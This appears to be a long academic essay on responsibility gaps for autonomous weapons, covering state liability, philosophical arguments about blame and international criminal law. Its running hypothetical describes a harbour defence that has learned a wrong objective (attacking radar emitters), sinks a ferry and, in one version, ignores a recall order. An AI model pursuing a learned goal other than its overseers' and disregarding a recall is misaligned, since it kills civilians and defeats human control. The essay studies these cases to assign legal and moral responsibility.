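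The award is weaker support than it first seems. The commission gave indiscriminate attacks as another example of unlawful conduct, so it did not require intent for every breach. Shells can also damage homes without the gunners mistaking anyone's identity. The award does show that destruction alone does not prove a violation, but the passage does not cover soldiers who aim at civilians they have mistaken for combatants.

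In 2017, the UK High Court ruled on the Campaign Against Arms Trade's challenge to British arms exports to Saudi Arabia. It said that the principle of distinction "prohibits intentional attacks against civilians". Pacholska concedes that this remark was arguably unnecessary to the decision. The Court of Appeal later explained that the main disagreement had been over the meaning of "serious violations" of IHL, particularly whether the phrase meant the same as war crimes.

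Some states have taken similar positions. In a 2009 report on its operation in Gaza, Israel called a commander's intent "critical" in reviewing compliance with the principle of distinction. Under New Zealand's military manual, a commander's decision is not unlawful if a place he honestly believed to be a military target turns out to be civilian. Under the US manual, commanders are to decide in good faith on the information available. The New Zealand passage mentions only honesty, while Milanovic also requires the belief to be reasonable. These tests also address whether a commander's decision was lawful, which does not necessarily settle what his state owes.

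In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on autonomous weapons, Gaeta and Bo lean towards an objective reading, under which a mistaken attack on civilians is a breach whatever the attacker believed. The ban on attacking civilians has express exceptions, such as for civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, and mistake is not among them. Because the ban is meant to give the victims of war as much protection as possible, they would not add an implied exception. The ILC Articles also do not list error among the circumstances that excuse a wrongful act. In the same issue, Abhimanyu Jain argues from international practice that honest and reasonable mistakes do not violate the ban.

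A comparison with criminal law also favours the objective reading. Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", but its basic rules on distinction do not contain that word. Some scholars infer that the drafters required a guilty mind only for the crime. Gaeta adds that evidence about targeting is often secret, and that having to prove a state of mind as well would make violations involving autonomous weapons still harder to establish.

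The two readings differ on who bears the loss from a reasonable mistake. If the rule is objective, a state may owe reparation even though its soldiers could not have done better. If a reasonable mistake prevents a breach, even blameless victims have no claim under the rule. The text supports Gaeta and Bo's reading, the limited state practice supports Milanovic's, and no court has clearly settled the matter.

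States' habit of paying without admitting liability does not settle the question either. Milanovic takes these payments as a sign that states do not regard honest and reasonable mistakes as violations. Pacholska accepts his conclusion as defensible but calls this argument for it "feeble", because states pay in the same way after obvious violations. In the Kunduz case, for example, the US military made condolence payments after its own investigators had found breaches of the law. Supporters of the objective reading can therefore treat the payments as neutral, since a government may pay out of sympathy, to keep an ally or because it expects to lose in court.

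### Villagers approaching a guarded base

Pacholska uses a hypothetical case to test how AI affects the problem. State Alpha has a base near the front line in a foreign country. A defensive weapon system guards the base and can identify people as threats if they carry weapons, come within a set perimeter and show signs of hostile intent, such as ignoring warnings or avoiding roads. One evening an enemy group attacks a nearby village. Civilians carrying machetes for protection flee across the fields in the dark towards the base. The system flags them as a possible target. Alpha's commander orders lights and audio warnings, but the civilians keep coming.

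In one variant, the commander asks human sentries to check. They confirm that the group appears hostile, and he authorises the system to fire. Pacholska assumes that no other precaution was feasible. On her reading of IHL, Alpha has not broken the law and owes the villagers nothing. She accepts that this is a responsibility gap, but says that it comes from IHL's treatment of mistakes and not from AI. The result would be the same if only the sentries had made an error, because it depends on whether the commander met his duty to verify the target.

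In the other variant, a fully autonomous system fires without anyone confirming the target. Pacholska finds a breach of both precaution and distinction, because Alpha did not do everything feasible to verify who was approaching. The commander's wrongful conduct was using such a system.

Her argument shows that replacing a sentry's error with a software error need not change the legal result. But her variant with the autonomous system also removes an available check, and the breach follows from the absence of that check. AI can therefore affect whether a state breaks the law by changing how the state verifies targets, even if the legal test stays the same. A stricter critic might also ask whether Alpha should have foreseen that refugees would avoid roads and carry tools, and should have changed the system's criteria before the war reached the village.

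Whether there is a responsibility gap depends on whether an honest mistake breaks the law. Under the objective reading, Alpha breaches the principle of distinction in both variants, because it attacked civilians who were taking no part in the fighting. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, also disputes that targeting mistakes must always leave an accountability gap.

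### Whose mistake sank the ferry?

A mistaken belief about the target is hard to find in the ferry case. No human mistook the ferry for a missile. The system correctly detected it as a radar emitter, so even if that detection is described as a belief, the belief was true.

People at State A did wrongly believe that their weapon would attack only missiles. To rely on that belief, State A would have to extend the excuse from mistakes about targets to mistakes about weapons. The 2005 award, the 2017 ruling and the New Zealand manual do not make that extension. State A could still argue that it had tested the system properly and had good reason to trust it, but that argument would concern its care in developing and using the weapon.

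The state could also try to call the sinking a technical error. Pacholska notes that lawyers have traditionally not treated harm from technical errors as a breach of IHL, but warns against putting every AI malfunction in that category. She distinguishes mechanical malfunctions from design failures that a state overlooked, where the state may be responsible for an inadequate weapons review. A learned objective looks more like a design failure, since every part of the system was working when the ferry sank. Gaeta doubts that a state could easily rely on force majeure, the excuse for events beyond its control, after an unintended engagement by an autonomous weapon.

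If distinction prohibited only intentional attacks on civilians, State A would have a strong defence, because none of its people had considered the ferry and so none had intended to attack it. Paying less attention to individual targets would then improve its legal position. Milanovic's version avoids this result by protecting only states that have taken every feasible precaution. On the objective reading, State B has a simpler claim, because the ferry was civilian and the system attacked it.

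In the harsher version of the case, State A cannot plead mistake about the target. The officer who sent the recall order knew the vessel was a ferry, and the attack continued anyway.

A ferry travelling at 15 knots takes half an hour to cover seven and a half nautical miles, which is long enough for a person to check what it is. This holds even if, as State A might argue, incoming missiles leave no time for a person to check each one.

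## 2004 to 2026: the argument that nobody can fairly be blamed

A state can owe reparation for the ferry even if none of its people deserves blame. Philosophers have mostly asked whether any engineer, officer or operator is at fault for what a learning machine does. Two papers, from 2004 and 2007, argued that sometimes nobody is, and much of the later debate responds to them.

### Knowledge and control

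In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias begins with the conditions that make blame fair. A person must know the relevant facts about what she is doing and be able to choose freely between alternatives in light of them. With ordinary machines, someone usually meets these conditions. An operating manual describes how a device will behave, which lets the user predict its behavior and therefore control it. If a candle burns normally and its owner sets fire to his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

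Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault even when no machine has learned anything. In his example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. He then supposes that the vehicle steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how hard each crossing was, and uses this to judge similar ground later. If it falls into a hole, the operator can point out that none of his commands sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on its own experience on Mars.

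The argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. A learning machine acts on patterns that it acquired from training or from its surroundings, and that no programmer wrote.
3. Its makers and users therefore cannot predict or control some of what it does.
4. It is unjust to hold them responsible for that part of its behaviour.

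The third step is most convincing for machines that keep learning in use. Matthias explains that developers can find out what a neural network has learned only by testing it from outside, and if the network keeps changing, earlier results may no longer apply. His example is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. The lift has to try things that turn out badly, so errors are part of how it works. If it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour and he misses an important meeting, Matthias would not hold the manufacturer responsible for the wait, though he might for selling such lifts without a warning.

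State A's harbour defence differs from the lift because it had finished learning before the navy switched it on. Its engineers could have tested the same system that later sank the ferry, so they had more control than the lift's makers. Matthias's robot pet is a closer example. It learns that galloping saves battery power, and it injures a child while running around the flat. The pet succeeds at something its makers wanted, and the harm comes from how it learned to do it.

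Matthias concludes that societies will not give up learning machines and must therefore deal with the gap in moral practice and in law. For most of the paper he treats moral and legal responsibility together. This goes too far for states, because the law can hold a state responsible for a soldier's conduct even when no superior could have prevented it.

### The programmer, the commander and the machine

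Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. In his central example, an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI system bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in the orders. The system fully understood the situation and acted for reasons, perhaps to avoid the burden of guarding prisoners or to frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an AI system does it.

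He gives two reasons for not blaming the programmers unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes on the responsibility. His more important reason is that a weapon that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

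Sparrow argues that it would be unfair to blame the commanding officer, even though he accepted the risk and seems the natural person to blame. Autonomous weapons choose their own targets, so the officer's orders influence what the weapon does without determining it, and he would take the blame for a decision he did not control. Sparrow grants that blaming him might be right if autonomy meant only that nobody can fully predict the weapon, since an officer who orders artillery fire remains responsible when shells land off target.

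Sparrow rules out blaming the machine because he thinks only something we could punish can be morally responsible. Punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer, and the suffering must matter enough that we would owe the machine compensation if it proved innocent. Dismantling a weapon does not meet that standard. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be as troubling as sending a human soldier.

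Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers to explain how all three can escape responsibility. Child soldiers make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not control them, but they do not understand enough to bear the responsibility themselves. He expects autonomous weapons to stay in this middle region for the foreseeable future. He concludes that using them is unethical, because an army wrongs its victims if nobody answers for their deaths, and wrongs its officers if it punishes them for what they could not control. Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time, but he expects fast combat and weak radio links to lead armies to drop the requirement.

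### Whether every death needs a culprit

Sparrow's conclusion rests on the premise that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks that killing people when nobody can answer for it treats them "like vermin", and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He makes an exception for accidents. He objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, so a single sinking would not be enough reason to condemn the harbour defence.

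State A could meet part of this demand by admitting that it sank the ferry, explaining how it happened and apologising to the families. But it cannot give them a person's reasons for attacking the ferry, because no person decided to attack it.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the premise. They argue that a weapon should be judged by whether it shares out the risks of war fairly, and that some deaths for which nobody deserves blame are morally acceptable, as are some deaths caused by bridges and medicines. They also deny that weapons can create the kind of responsibility gap Sparrow describes.

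### Blame for sending the weapon

Nobody disputes that a person who programs a weapon to kill civilians is responsible for their deaths. Oimann's (2023) review of the debate, *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, calls such situations easy cases. In hard cases, a weapon causes harm although no human intended the harm or acted carelessly. Oimann attributes some of the disagreement about hard cases to writers considering different activities, since a person can be responsible for designing, producing, selling, deploying or using a weapon.

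Simpson and Müller use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers against him. They accept that nobody may be fully responsible for what some children do. In 1993, two ten-year-old boys abducted and murdered a toddler in Britain, and if their parents could not have foreseen it, no adult was to blame. But the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, abducted children and made them fight. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and his lieutenants are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out, because they gave weapons to people who lacked the competence to use them. In the same way, it is negligent to let a learner driver drive alone, even if he can almost drive.

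This answers the comparison well, but it does not settle the ferry case. Kony wanted unjust killings, and everyone knows that a learner lacks skill. An officer whose test reports show a nearly perfect harbour defence has no such warning. Simpson and Müller's reply therefore works only if the people who deployed the weapon knew, or should have found out, that it might attack the wrong target.

Sparrow's conclusion also creates a difficulty for his argument. If he is right that using these weapons is wrong, then an officer who understands why and uses one anyway knowingly does something wrong that he could have avoided, and others can fairly blame him for it. Sparrow could answer that the officer is blamed for taking a risk, not for killing the particular people who died. But the officer would still bear some blame for the choice that led to their deaths.

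Armed forces already hold commanders responsible for things they did not directly control. Filler's 2026 book chapter, *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship is in a negligent collision. The navy relieves her of command anyway. Filler explains that the navy removes captains for failing to build crews that act responsibly without constant supervision, not for every failure.

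The comparison with a machine is imperfect because someone on the bridge was negligent, so the captain is not the only person who can be held responsible for the collision. Losing a command also differs from being morally guilty, and criminal courts convict commanders on narrower grounds. Even so, the example counts against a general rule that people are responsible only for acts they personally control.

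### Sharing out the risk in advance

Engineers have long worked with systems that sometimes kill people. Simpson and Müller use a bridge to show how a society can divide responsibility beforehand. Its designers might have to make it last 100 years at temperatures from –20 to +50 °C, carrying vehicles of up to five tons. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. If a driver takes a seven-ton lorry across and the bridge collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. If the cause is rain so heavy that it falls only once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because a stronger bridge would have been a poor use of money.

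They add that compensation does not require blame. A company that sells a useful malaria drug may owe money to a patient who suffers hallucinations from it, even if the company was right to sell it.

Simpson and Müller propose two conditions for autonomous weapons. Civilians on the other side must face less risk than they would from an all-human force, and that risk must be as low as technology allows. They do not think it is enough to reduce the total number of deaths. Suppose that each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million of them but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Expected deaths fall to 11, but a million people are put at greater risk for the benefit of the rest. Another policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the other half. Expected deaths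 fall to 10, and everyone is safer. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can resemble the second policy, even though the soldiers these weapons replace gain more than the civilians do.

State A's system looks more like the first. It may protect thousands of people in the harbour from missiles, but it makes passengers on neutral ships with radar less safe than they would be with a human crew, which would have had half an hour to identify the ferry. The system therefore fails Simpson and Müller's test even if it saves lives overall. A ferry using radar near a harbour is also an ordinary event, more like a five-ton lorry on a bridge than a once-in-300-years flood. Any sensible specification for the system would have covered it, so on their account an engineer, an official or a commander is probably to blame.

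Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that the scheme comes close to assuming what it has to prove. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but the debate is about whether anyone can set comparable standards for AI systems, whose behaviour may be hard to foresee and depends on manufacturers, programmers and users together. Matthias had anticipated the statistical approach in a footnote, writing that even if 97% of lifts run almost perfectly, this does not establish who is responsible when one fails.

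Their objection applies more strongly to the general scheme than to the ferry. It may be impossible to list everything a learning system could encounter, but any list for a harbour would include neutral shipping.

### Control before the weapon is switched on

Filler argues that any accountability gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and is not built into the technology. In his account, commanders exercise judgment when they plan an operation, authorise certain kinds of target and set limits for the system, so they do not need to be able to interrupt each attack. If the system stays within those limits, the commander has delegated carrying out the attack but remains responsible for it. As weapons become too fast for people to intervene, more of the responsibility rests on these earlier decisions.

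Control before deployment works well for a system that does what its settings describe. State A's officers could limit the harbour defence to a set area and period, and it would stay within both limits. They could also authorise it to attack only missiles, but that instruction would not constrain a system that had learned to attack radar emitters, and the operator's screen might not show the difference. Control before deployment covers a learned objective only if somebody has checked that the objective matches the settings.

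Filler adds that commanders must not use a system, however advanced, that they cannot reliably understand in the conditions where it will operate. In one of his examples, which resembles the ferry, a system trained in cities learns to treat certain behaviour as hostile, and an army then uses it in the countryside, where that behaviour is ordinary. Filler attributes the failure to the person who trusted the system's certification without considering the new setting, not to the machine.

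Under this rule, somebody is to blame whenever an army uses a weapon it does not understand well enough. The rule also brings Filler close to Sparrow in practice, because both would keep such a weapon out of use. But Filler adds that a commander who refuses a more precise AI system may be accepting civilian deaths he could have avoided.

### Whether the gap is new, and how many there are

Several philosophers deny that autonomous machines create a responsibility gap. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, calls Sparrow's argument flawed and finds nothing wrong in principle with autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that there are gaps but think machine learning has only worsened the old "problem of many hands", in which so many people in a large company or bureaucracy contribute to a harm that it is hard to blame any of them.

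They also argue that "responsibility gap" covers at least four different problems. Two concern explanation. A doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis may be unable to tell her patient why she reached it, and a welfare office may be unable to account publicly for decisions made with a private contractor's software. State liability could help with some of the four problems.

| Gap | What is missing | What a state's liability could do |
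|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | Compensate the victims, but not identify a culprit |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain to each other why they acted as they did | Very little |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to a public forum | Put pressure on a government to explain itself, if some court or commission can hear the claim |
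| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | Give the state a reason to improve training and testing |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci write that blame serves several purposes, including expressing condemnation, discouraging bad conduct and compensating victims. Liability is most useful for compensation. State A can pay the ferry passengers' families without anyone establishing who was at fault. The payment may also encourage the government to be more careful, but it does not condemn any person, and taxpayers bear the cost.

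The gap in active responsibility is probably the most important one before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe soldiers who know that they must use an AI weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so, or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. Paying damages afterwards does not train soldiers or help them resist that pressure. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call it "legal solutionism" to believe that new liability rules alone are enough.

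### Whom people blame in practice

People may want to punish someone even when nobody deserves it. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher called this mismatch a retribution gap. He warned that the public might turn on innocent engineers or officers, that manufacturers might shift blame onto their machines, and that repeated disappointment might weaken trust in the law. In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) replies that wanting retribution does not justify punishing anyone if there is no clear candidate for blame.

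Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested how people judge a version of Sparrow's example. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers. Each participant read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. For some participants the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and for the others it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated the wrongness of the bombing and the responsibility of the pilot and the general on seven-point scales.

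Participants considered the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held EMEX2 less morally responsible than Woods, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. A standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.8 large. But participants did not dismiss the idea that a machine could be responsible, since EMEX2's average rating was above the middle of the scale overall and in the United States and Germany. In Japan it was not clearly different from the middle.

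Participants blamed the general more when he had sent the machine, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations depending on the country. American and German participants clearly held him responsible only in that version, while Japanese participants did so in both. Even then, participants blamed him less than they blamed the human pilot for carrying out the bombing. The average blame for pilot and general together was about the same whether the pilot was a human or a machine, which suggests that participants shifted blame instead of withholding it.

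*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) used the amount people punished others as an indication of blame. According to Kneer and Christen, it found that superiors escape more punishment by delegating to a machine than to a person. This seems at odds with General Smith's higher ratings, but the studies measured different things, and people may call a general responsible without being willing to punish him.

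The survey tested one story in three rich democracies, and each participant read only one version. Its results also cannot show who deserves blame. But they give some support to Danaher's worry about scapegoats, because people assigned a good deal of responsibility to a machine that nearly all philosophers consider unfit for it. After a sinking like the ferry's, a government could exploit this by blaming the AI.

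### What a learned objective adds

Sparrow's point about artillery helps show how a learned objective differs from unpredictability. Shells scatter around the place where gunners aim, so an officer who knows roughly how far they scatter can decide how close to a village it is safe to fire. The harbour defence hit the ship it aimed at, so a more accurate weapon would have sunk the ferry more reliably. The officer could not have foreseen this from an average error rate either, because the errors all fall on harmless ships that use radar. In these respects the sinking is closer to Sparrow's bombing than to a stray shell, which strengthens his argument.

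The system also fits part of his description of the middle region, where machines have "internal states that function as ends". Simpson and Müller suggest that makers lose responsibility once a system can decide on its own ends. Until then, they write, programmers have set the ends and the system cannot revise them. A learned objective fits neither case, since no programmer had set the harbour defence's objective, yet the system could not revise it once training had ended.

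Other features of the case count against Sparrow's argument. State A's engineers built every scene the system learned from, whereas parents have little control over what their adult children experience. Learned objectives can also be quite regular, as Brown and Young's maze experiments showed, and regular behaviour is easier to discover than random behaviour if someone tries the right case. A single simulated ferry with its radar on might have been enough to reveal the problem.

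Blame also depends on what the engineers knew about the general danger. If nobody had ever seen a system learn the wrong goal, they could honestly say they had no reason to look for one. That has been much harder to say since the maze experiments of 2025 and 2026. A developer now knows that her system may have learned the wrong goal, although she does not know which one. People often deserve blame for harm they could foresee only in general terms. A builder who leaves a pit uncovered can be blamed when someone falls in, even if he could not have known who it would be. Once the risk is known, deploying the system becomes more like firing artillery near a village, a case in which Sparrow accepts that the officer is responsible.

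However, a general warning should not be enough to pass the blame on. Suppose the manufacturer had told the navy that its system "may pursue unintended objectives". That is true of many trained systems and gives an officer nothing to act on. Yet Sparrow's first reason for excluding programmers would seem to let the company hand over its responsibility just by giving that warning. It is fairer to ask who could have investigated the general risk and found the specific problem. In the ferry case, those people are the engineers who ran the simulator and the officials who accepted the system without asking what was in it.

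In the harsher version, it would be unfair to blame the officer whose recall order failed. The people who approved the system have a weaker defence, because checking that a weapon breaks off an attack when ordered to is an obvious test, even to someone who knows nothing about learned objectives.

Even careful people using the best tests of their time will probably miss some wrong objectives, because no simulator can produce every situation. Nobody would deserve blame for the first sinking in such a case. After that, State A's officers would know what the system attacks, and anyone who left a copy of it running in another harbour would be knowingly putting the next ferry at risk.

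## 2015 to 2026: punishing a person, or making the state pay without fault

Sparrow asked whom it would be fair to blame when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, while lawyers ask whom a court could convict or order to pay. *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, examined the likely defendants and concluded that nearly all of them would escape liability.

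An operator who switches on a fully autonomous weapon usually does not intend to kill civilians. A commander may learn of an unlawful attack too late to stop it. Programmers and manufacturers work far from the battlefield and may not foresee what the weapon will do there. The weapon cannot stand trial, because international criminal courts generally try only human beings. Human Rights Watch accepted that a court could convict someone who deliberately used such a weapon to kill civilians, but it expected most cases to lack that intent. It called on states to ban fully autonomous weapons by treaty.

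Human Rights Watch wrote that responsibility "could be assigned relatively easily to the user state" and gave the state little attention. It concentrated on individuals because it wanted punishment that would deter future crimes and show victims that someone had been condemned. State B could therefore have a good claim over the ferry even if Human Rights Watch is right about every person involved.

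### Who carries out the attack

Human Rights Watch treated the robot as the one that performs the criminal act. Since a robot has no guilty mind, the crime is incomplete, and a superior cannot be held responsible for it.

Gaeta disagrees about who carries out the attack. In her view, it is whoever uses the weapon, even if software finds and selects the target. Lawyers already reason this way about ordinary weapons. If a missile's guidance fails and it hits a school instead of a barracks, the soldier who fired it has still launched the attack, and the failure is relevant only to what he knew and intended.

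The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to direct an attack intentionally against civilians. State A's operator could argue in his defence that he never directed anything at a ferry. Gaeta answers that the court's official list of the elements of the crime mentions directing an attack separately from the civilian status of the target, which would make little sense if "directing" already meant aiming at civilians.

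A few scholars argue instead that an AI system can commit a criminal act itself, because any physical movement counts as an act whether or not anyone willed it. Gaeta considers this debate theoretical, since in practice the law focuses on the user. She cites the conviction of a Tesla driver whose car ran a red light on Autopilot near Los Angeles in 2019 and killed two people. The comparison is imperfect because Tesla requires drivers to stay alert, while State A's operator had no such task once the harbour defence was running. The conviction still supports her view that automation does not by itself relieve the user of responsibility.

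If Gaeta is right, the operator who activated the harbour defence performed the act, and only his state of mind is in doubt. The engineers are harder to hold criminally responsible because programmers usually finish their work in peacetime, which makes it hard to show the required link to an armed conflict. Gaeta suggests a possible basis for their liability. Article 36 of Protocol I obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful to use, and courts might treat this as a duty of the individuals who develop and acquire weapons too. She presents this as an idea that still needs work.

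### How much an officer must know

Lawyers distinguish several states of mind in an officer whose attack kills civilians. He may want to kill them. He may not want to, but know that the attack is practically certain to do so. He may see a real risk and accept it, which is recklessness or, in a related concept in continental European law, dolus eventualis. Or he may overlook a danger that a careful officer would have noticed, which is negligence.

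Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events", and the ICC has read this as requiring near certainty. The lawyers Massingham and McKenzie conclude that the statute does not cover recklessness, which would make it very hard to prosecute anyone over a weapon that has "gone rogue".

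The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a broader view in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at Sarajevo. It held that the crime of attacking civilians can be committed recklessly. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco 2026) traces this approach to the ICRC's commentary on Protocol I, under which a person acts wilfully if he accepts the possibility of a result without being certain of it. Simple negligence is not enough under either approach.

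The difference matters most for indiscriminate attacks, which are not aimed at any particular military target. Protocol I prohibits them, but the Rome Statute expressly criminalizes mainly the disproportionate ones, and only in wars between states. Prosecutors would have to charge most of the others as attacks on civilians, which is difficult if that crime requires direct intent.

In 2021 Bo proposed that courts treat some conscious risk-taking as meeting the intent requirement. According to *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* (2021), a summary from her own institute, the Asser Institute, she thought this would better cover someone who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians in an AI-supported attack. But she also found that most situations would fall short of even this lower standard, because automation changes what people see and understand, and an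 operator cannot consciously accept a risk he does not notice.

### Command responsibility

A commander can be guilty of a crime that he neither ordered nor carried out. According to Coco, he must have had effective control over the people who committed the crime, known or had reason to know about it, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it or punish them. The Rome Statute also covers military commanders who "should have known".

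Human Rights Watch found problems with applying every part of command responsibility to autonomous weapons, although the doctrine seems well suited to them. A robot cannot commit the underlying crime. Its commander may have no warning of what it will do, or no way to stop it in time, and punishing the robot afterwards would be pointless.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose that judges treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". They focus on software that recommends targets to people, such as Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems. Under their approach, a court could treat developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders too, and convict them for crimes the software helped bring about.

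Coco doubts that software can be a subordinate, because controlling a tool is different from controlling a person who can understand and obey an order. He writes that an AI system "*is* an instrument", rather than something being used like one. The Rome Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Treating a program as a soldier comes close to that, so Scharf and Bazzy's proposal would be safer as an amendment to the Statute than as an interpretation of it.

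It may also be unnecessary. Gaeta argues that the human user carries out the attack. If so, a prosecutor can look for a crime by that user and then ask what his superiors knew. Coco accepts that superiors can be responsible when human subordinates misuse AI. In such cases the doctrine applies as usual, but only if the user had the state of mind that the crime requires.

### The first sinking and the second

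When the first ferry sinks, the operator believes he has switched on a defence against missiles. He neither wants nor expects to kill civilians. His commander believes the same. Neither is guilty of a war crime under either approach, and the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for. The engineers who left neutral ships out of the simulation may have been careless, but international criminal law does not generally punish carelessness. State A could still prosecute them for negligent killing if its own law allows it.

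Suppose the navy switches the system back on and it sinks a second ferry. The legal result depends on what the responsible officer learned between the two sinkings.

| What the officer knows | Under the Rome Statute | If recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that suggests a danger to civilian ships | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| The system sank a ferry, and nobody has found out why | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty, if he accepted the risk of another sinking |
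| The system attacks every radar emitter, and a ferry is due | Probably guilty | Guilty |

One of Coco's scenarios resembles the middle row. A general knows that an autonomous weapon has previously mistaken civilians for combatants, dismisses the concerns because he is under pressure to get results, and deploys the weapon in a city, where it destroys a school. Coco concludes that the general could be guilty as a perpetrator if recklessness is enough.

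The last row shows that, unexpectedly, intent is easier to prove for a learned objective than for a random fault, once the officer understands the objective and can predict what the system will attack. Suppose a random fault makes a weapon fire on one in 100 passing ferries. If 20 ferries pass in a week, the chance that it attacks at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. An officer who knows this is taking a serious risk, but he is far from certain that anyone will die. If the system has instead learned to attack radar emitters, it will probably attack the first ferry that comes within range.

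Human Rights Watch asked whether an unlawful act by one robot would put commanders on notice about that robot only, or about every robot with the same programming. When the objective is learned, notice should usually extend to every copy. A commander in another harbour who has read the report on the first sinking can't plausibly rely on his own system's clean record.

But a user might prefer not to know the risks. In *I Plead Ignorance* (2026), Kwik argues that the unpredictability of modern AI gives users more opportunities to stay ignorant, even after an incident that killed civilians. He models how a user's state of mind changes after hearing of such an incident, depending on whether the user investigates. An investigation may give the user the knowledge that would make him guilty next time. The law therefore rewards users who neglect their duties to monitor their weapons and study earlier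 attacks.

In the ferry case, an officer who writes "technical error" and closes the file stays in the middle row of the table, where the ICC would probably acquit him. If he orders a full inquiry instead, he moves to the last row unless he also withdraws or repairs the system. Some national courts reduce the advantage of not investigating by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The "should have known" test for commanders also reduces it, but that test requires a crime by a subordinate, who may be just as ignorant.

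In the harsher version of the case, the officer whose recall order failed is not guilty, because he tried to prevent the attack. That reason would not apply to an operator who watched the system approach a ferry and did nothing. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) considers whether an operator is responsible for failing to suspend an attack when a weapon set to attack tanks instead attacks a bus full of civilians. Coco thinks that a user may be guilty if he had a duty to stop the system, realised what it was doing and deliberately let it continue.

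Even a strong case might never go to trial at the ICC. The court could have jurisdiction if State A is a member, or if State B is a member and the ferry is on its shipping register. The second route applied to an Israeli raid in 2010 that killed ten people on a flotilla bound for Gaza, because one of the ships sailed under the flag of the Comoros. In 2014 the prosecutor found reason to believe that Israeli soldiers had committed war crimes, but declined to investigate because the potential cases were not grave enough. A prosecutor might decline to investigate the deaths of 12 people on a ferry for the same reason.

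### Whether human mistakes leave the same gap

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks critics exaggerate the importance of cases in which nobody is guilty. In a 2023 article, he pointed out that if a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians, a soldier who had no reason to suspect the fault commits no crime. Nor does a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank. Heller concluded that the gap created by autonomous weapons is worrying only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. He expected it to be smaller because he thought machines would make fewer mistakes.

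Bo replied in 2025 that armies usually combine machines and humans rather than choose between them, and that each influences the other's errors. She cites a +972 Magazine report in which a source said Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target Lavender had marked before authorising a bombing. If the target was the wrong person, it is hard to say whether the mistake was the software's or the human's.

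She also doubts that anyone has the figures needed for Heller's comparison. Armed forces keep much of the relevant information secret, and states have not agreed what error rate would make a weapon unlawful. A system's results on one set of test data may be weak evidence of how it will perform in another place.

Heller makes the stronger argument about current law. If nobody is guilty of the first sinking, the same is true of many other tragedies of war. Bo mostly argues about what the law should be. She wants courts to pay more attention to failures of supervision and to foreseeable risks, so that armies cannot dismiss repeated failures as unavoidable mistakes. She also warns against convicting whoever happened to be nearest. In some aviation accidents, people blamed the pilot even though automated systems had taken over much of the control.

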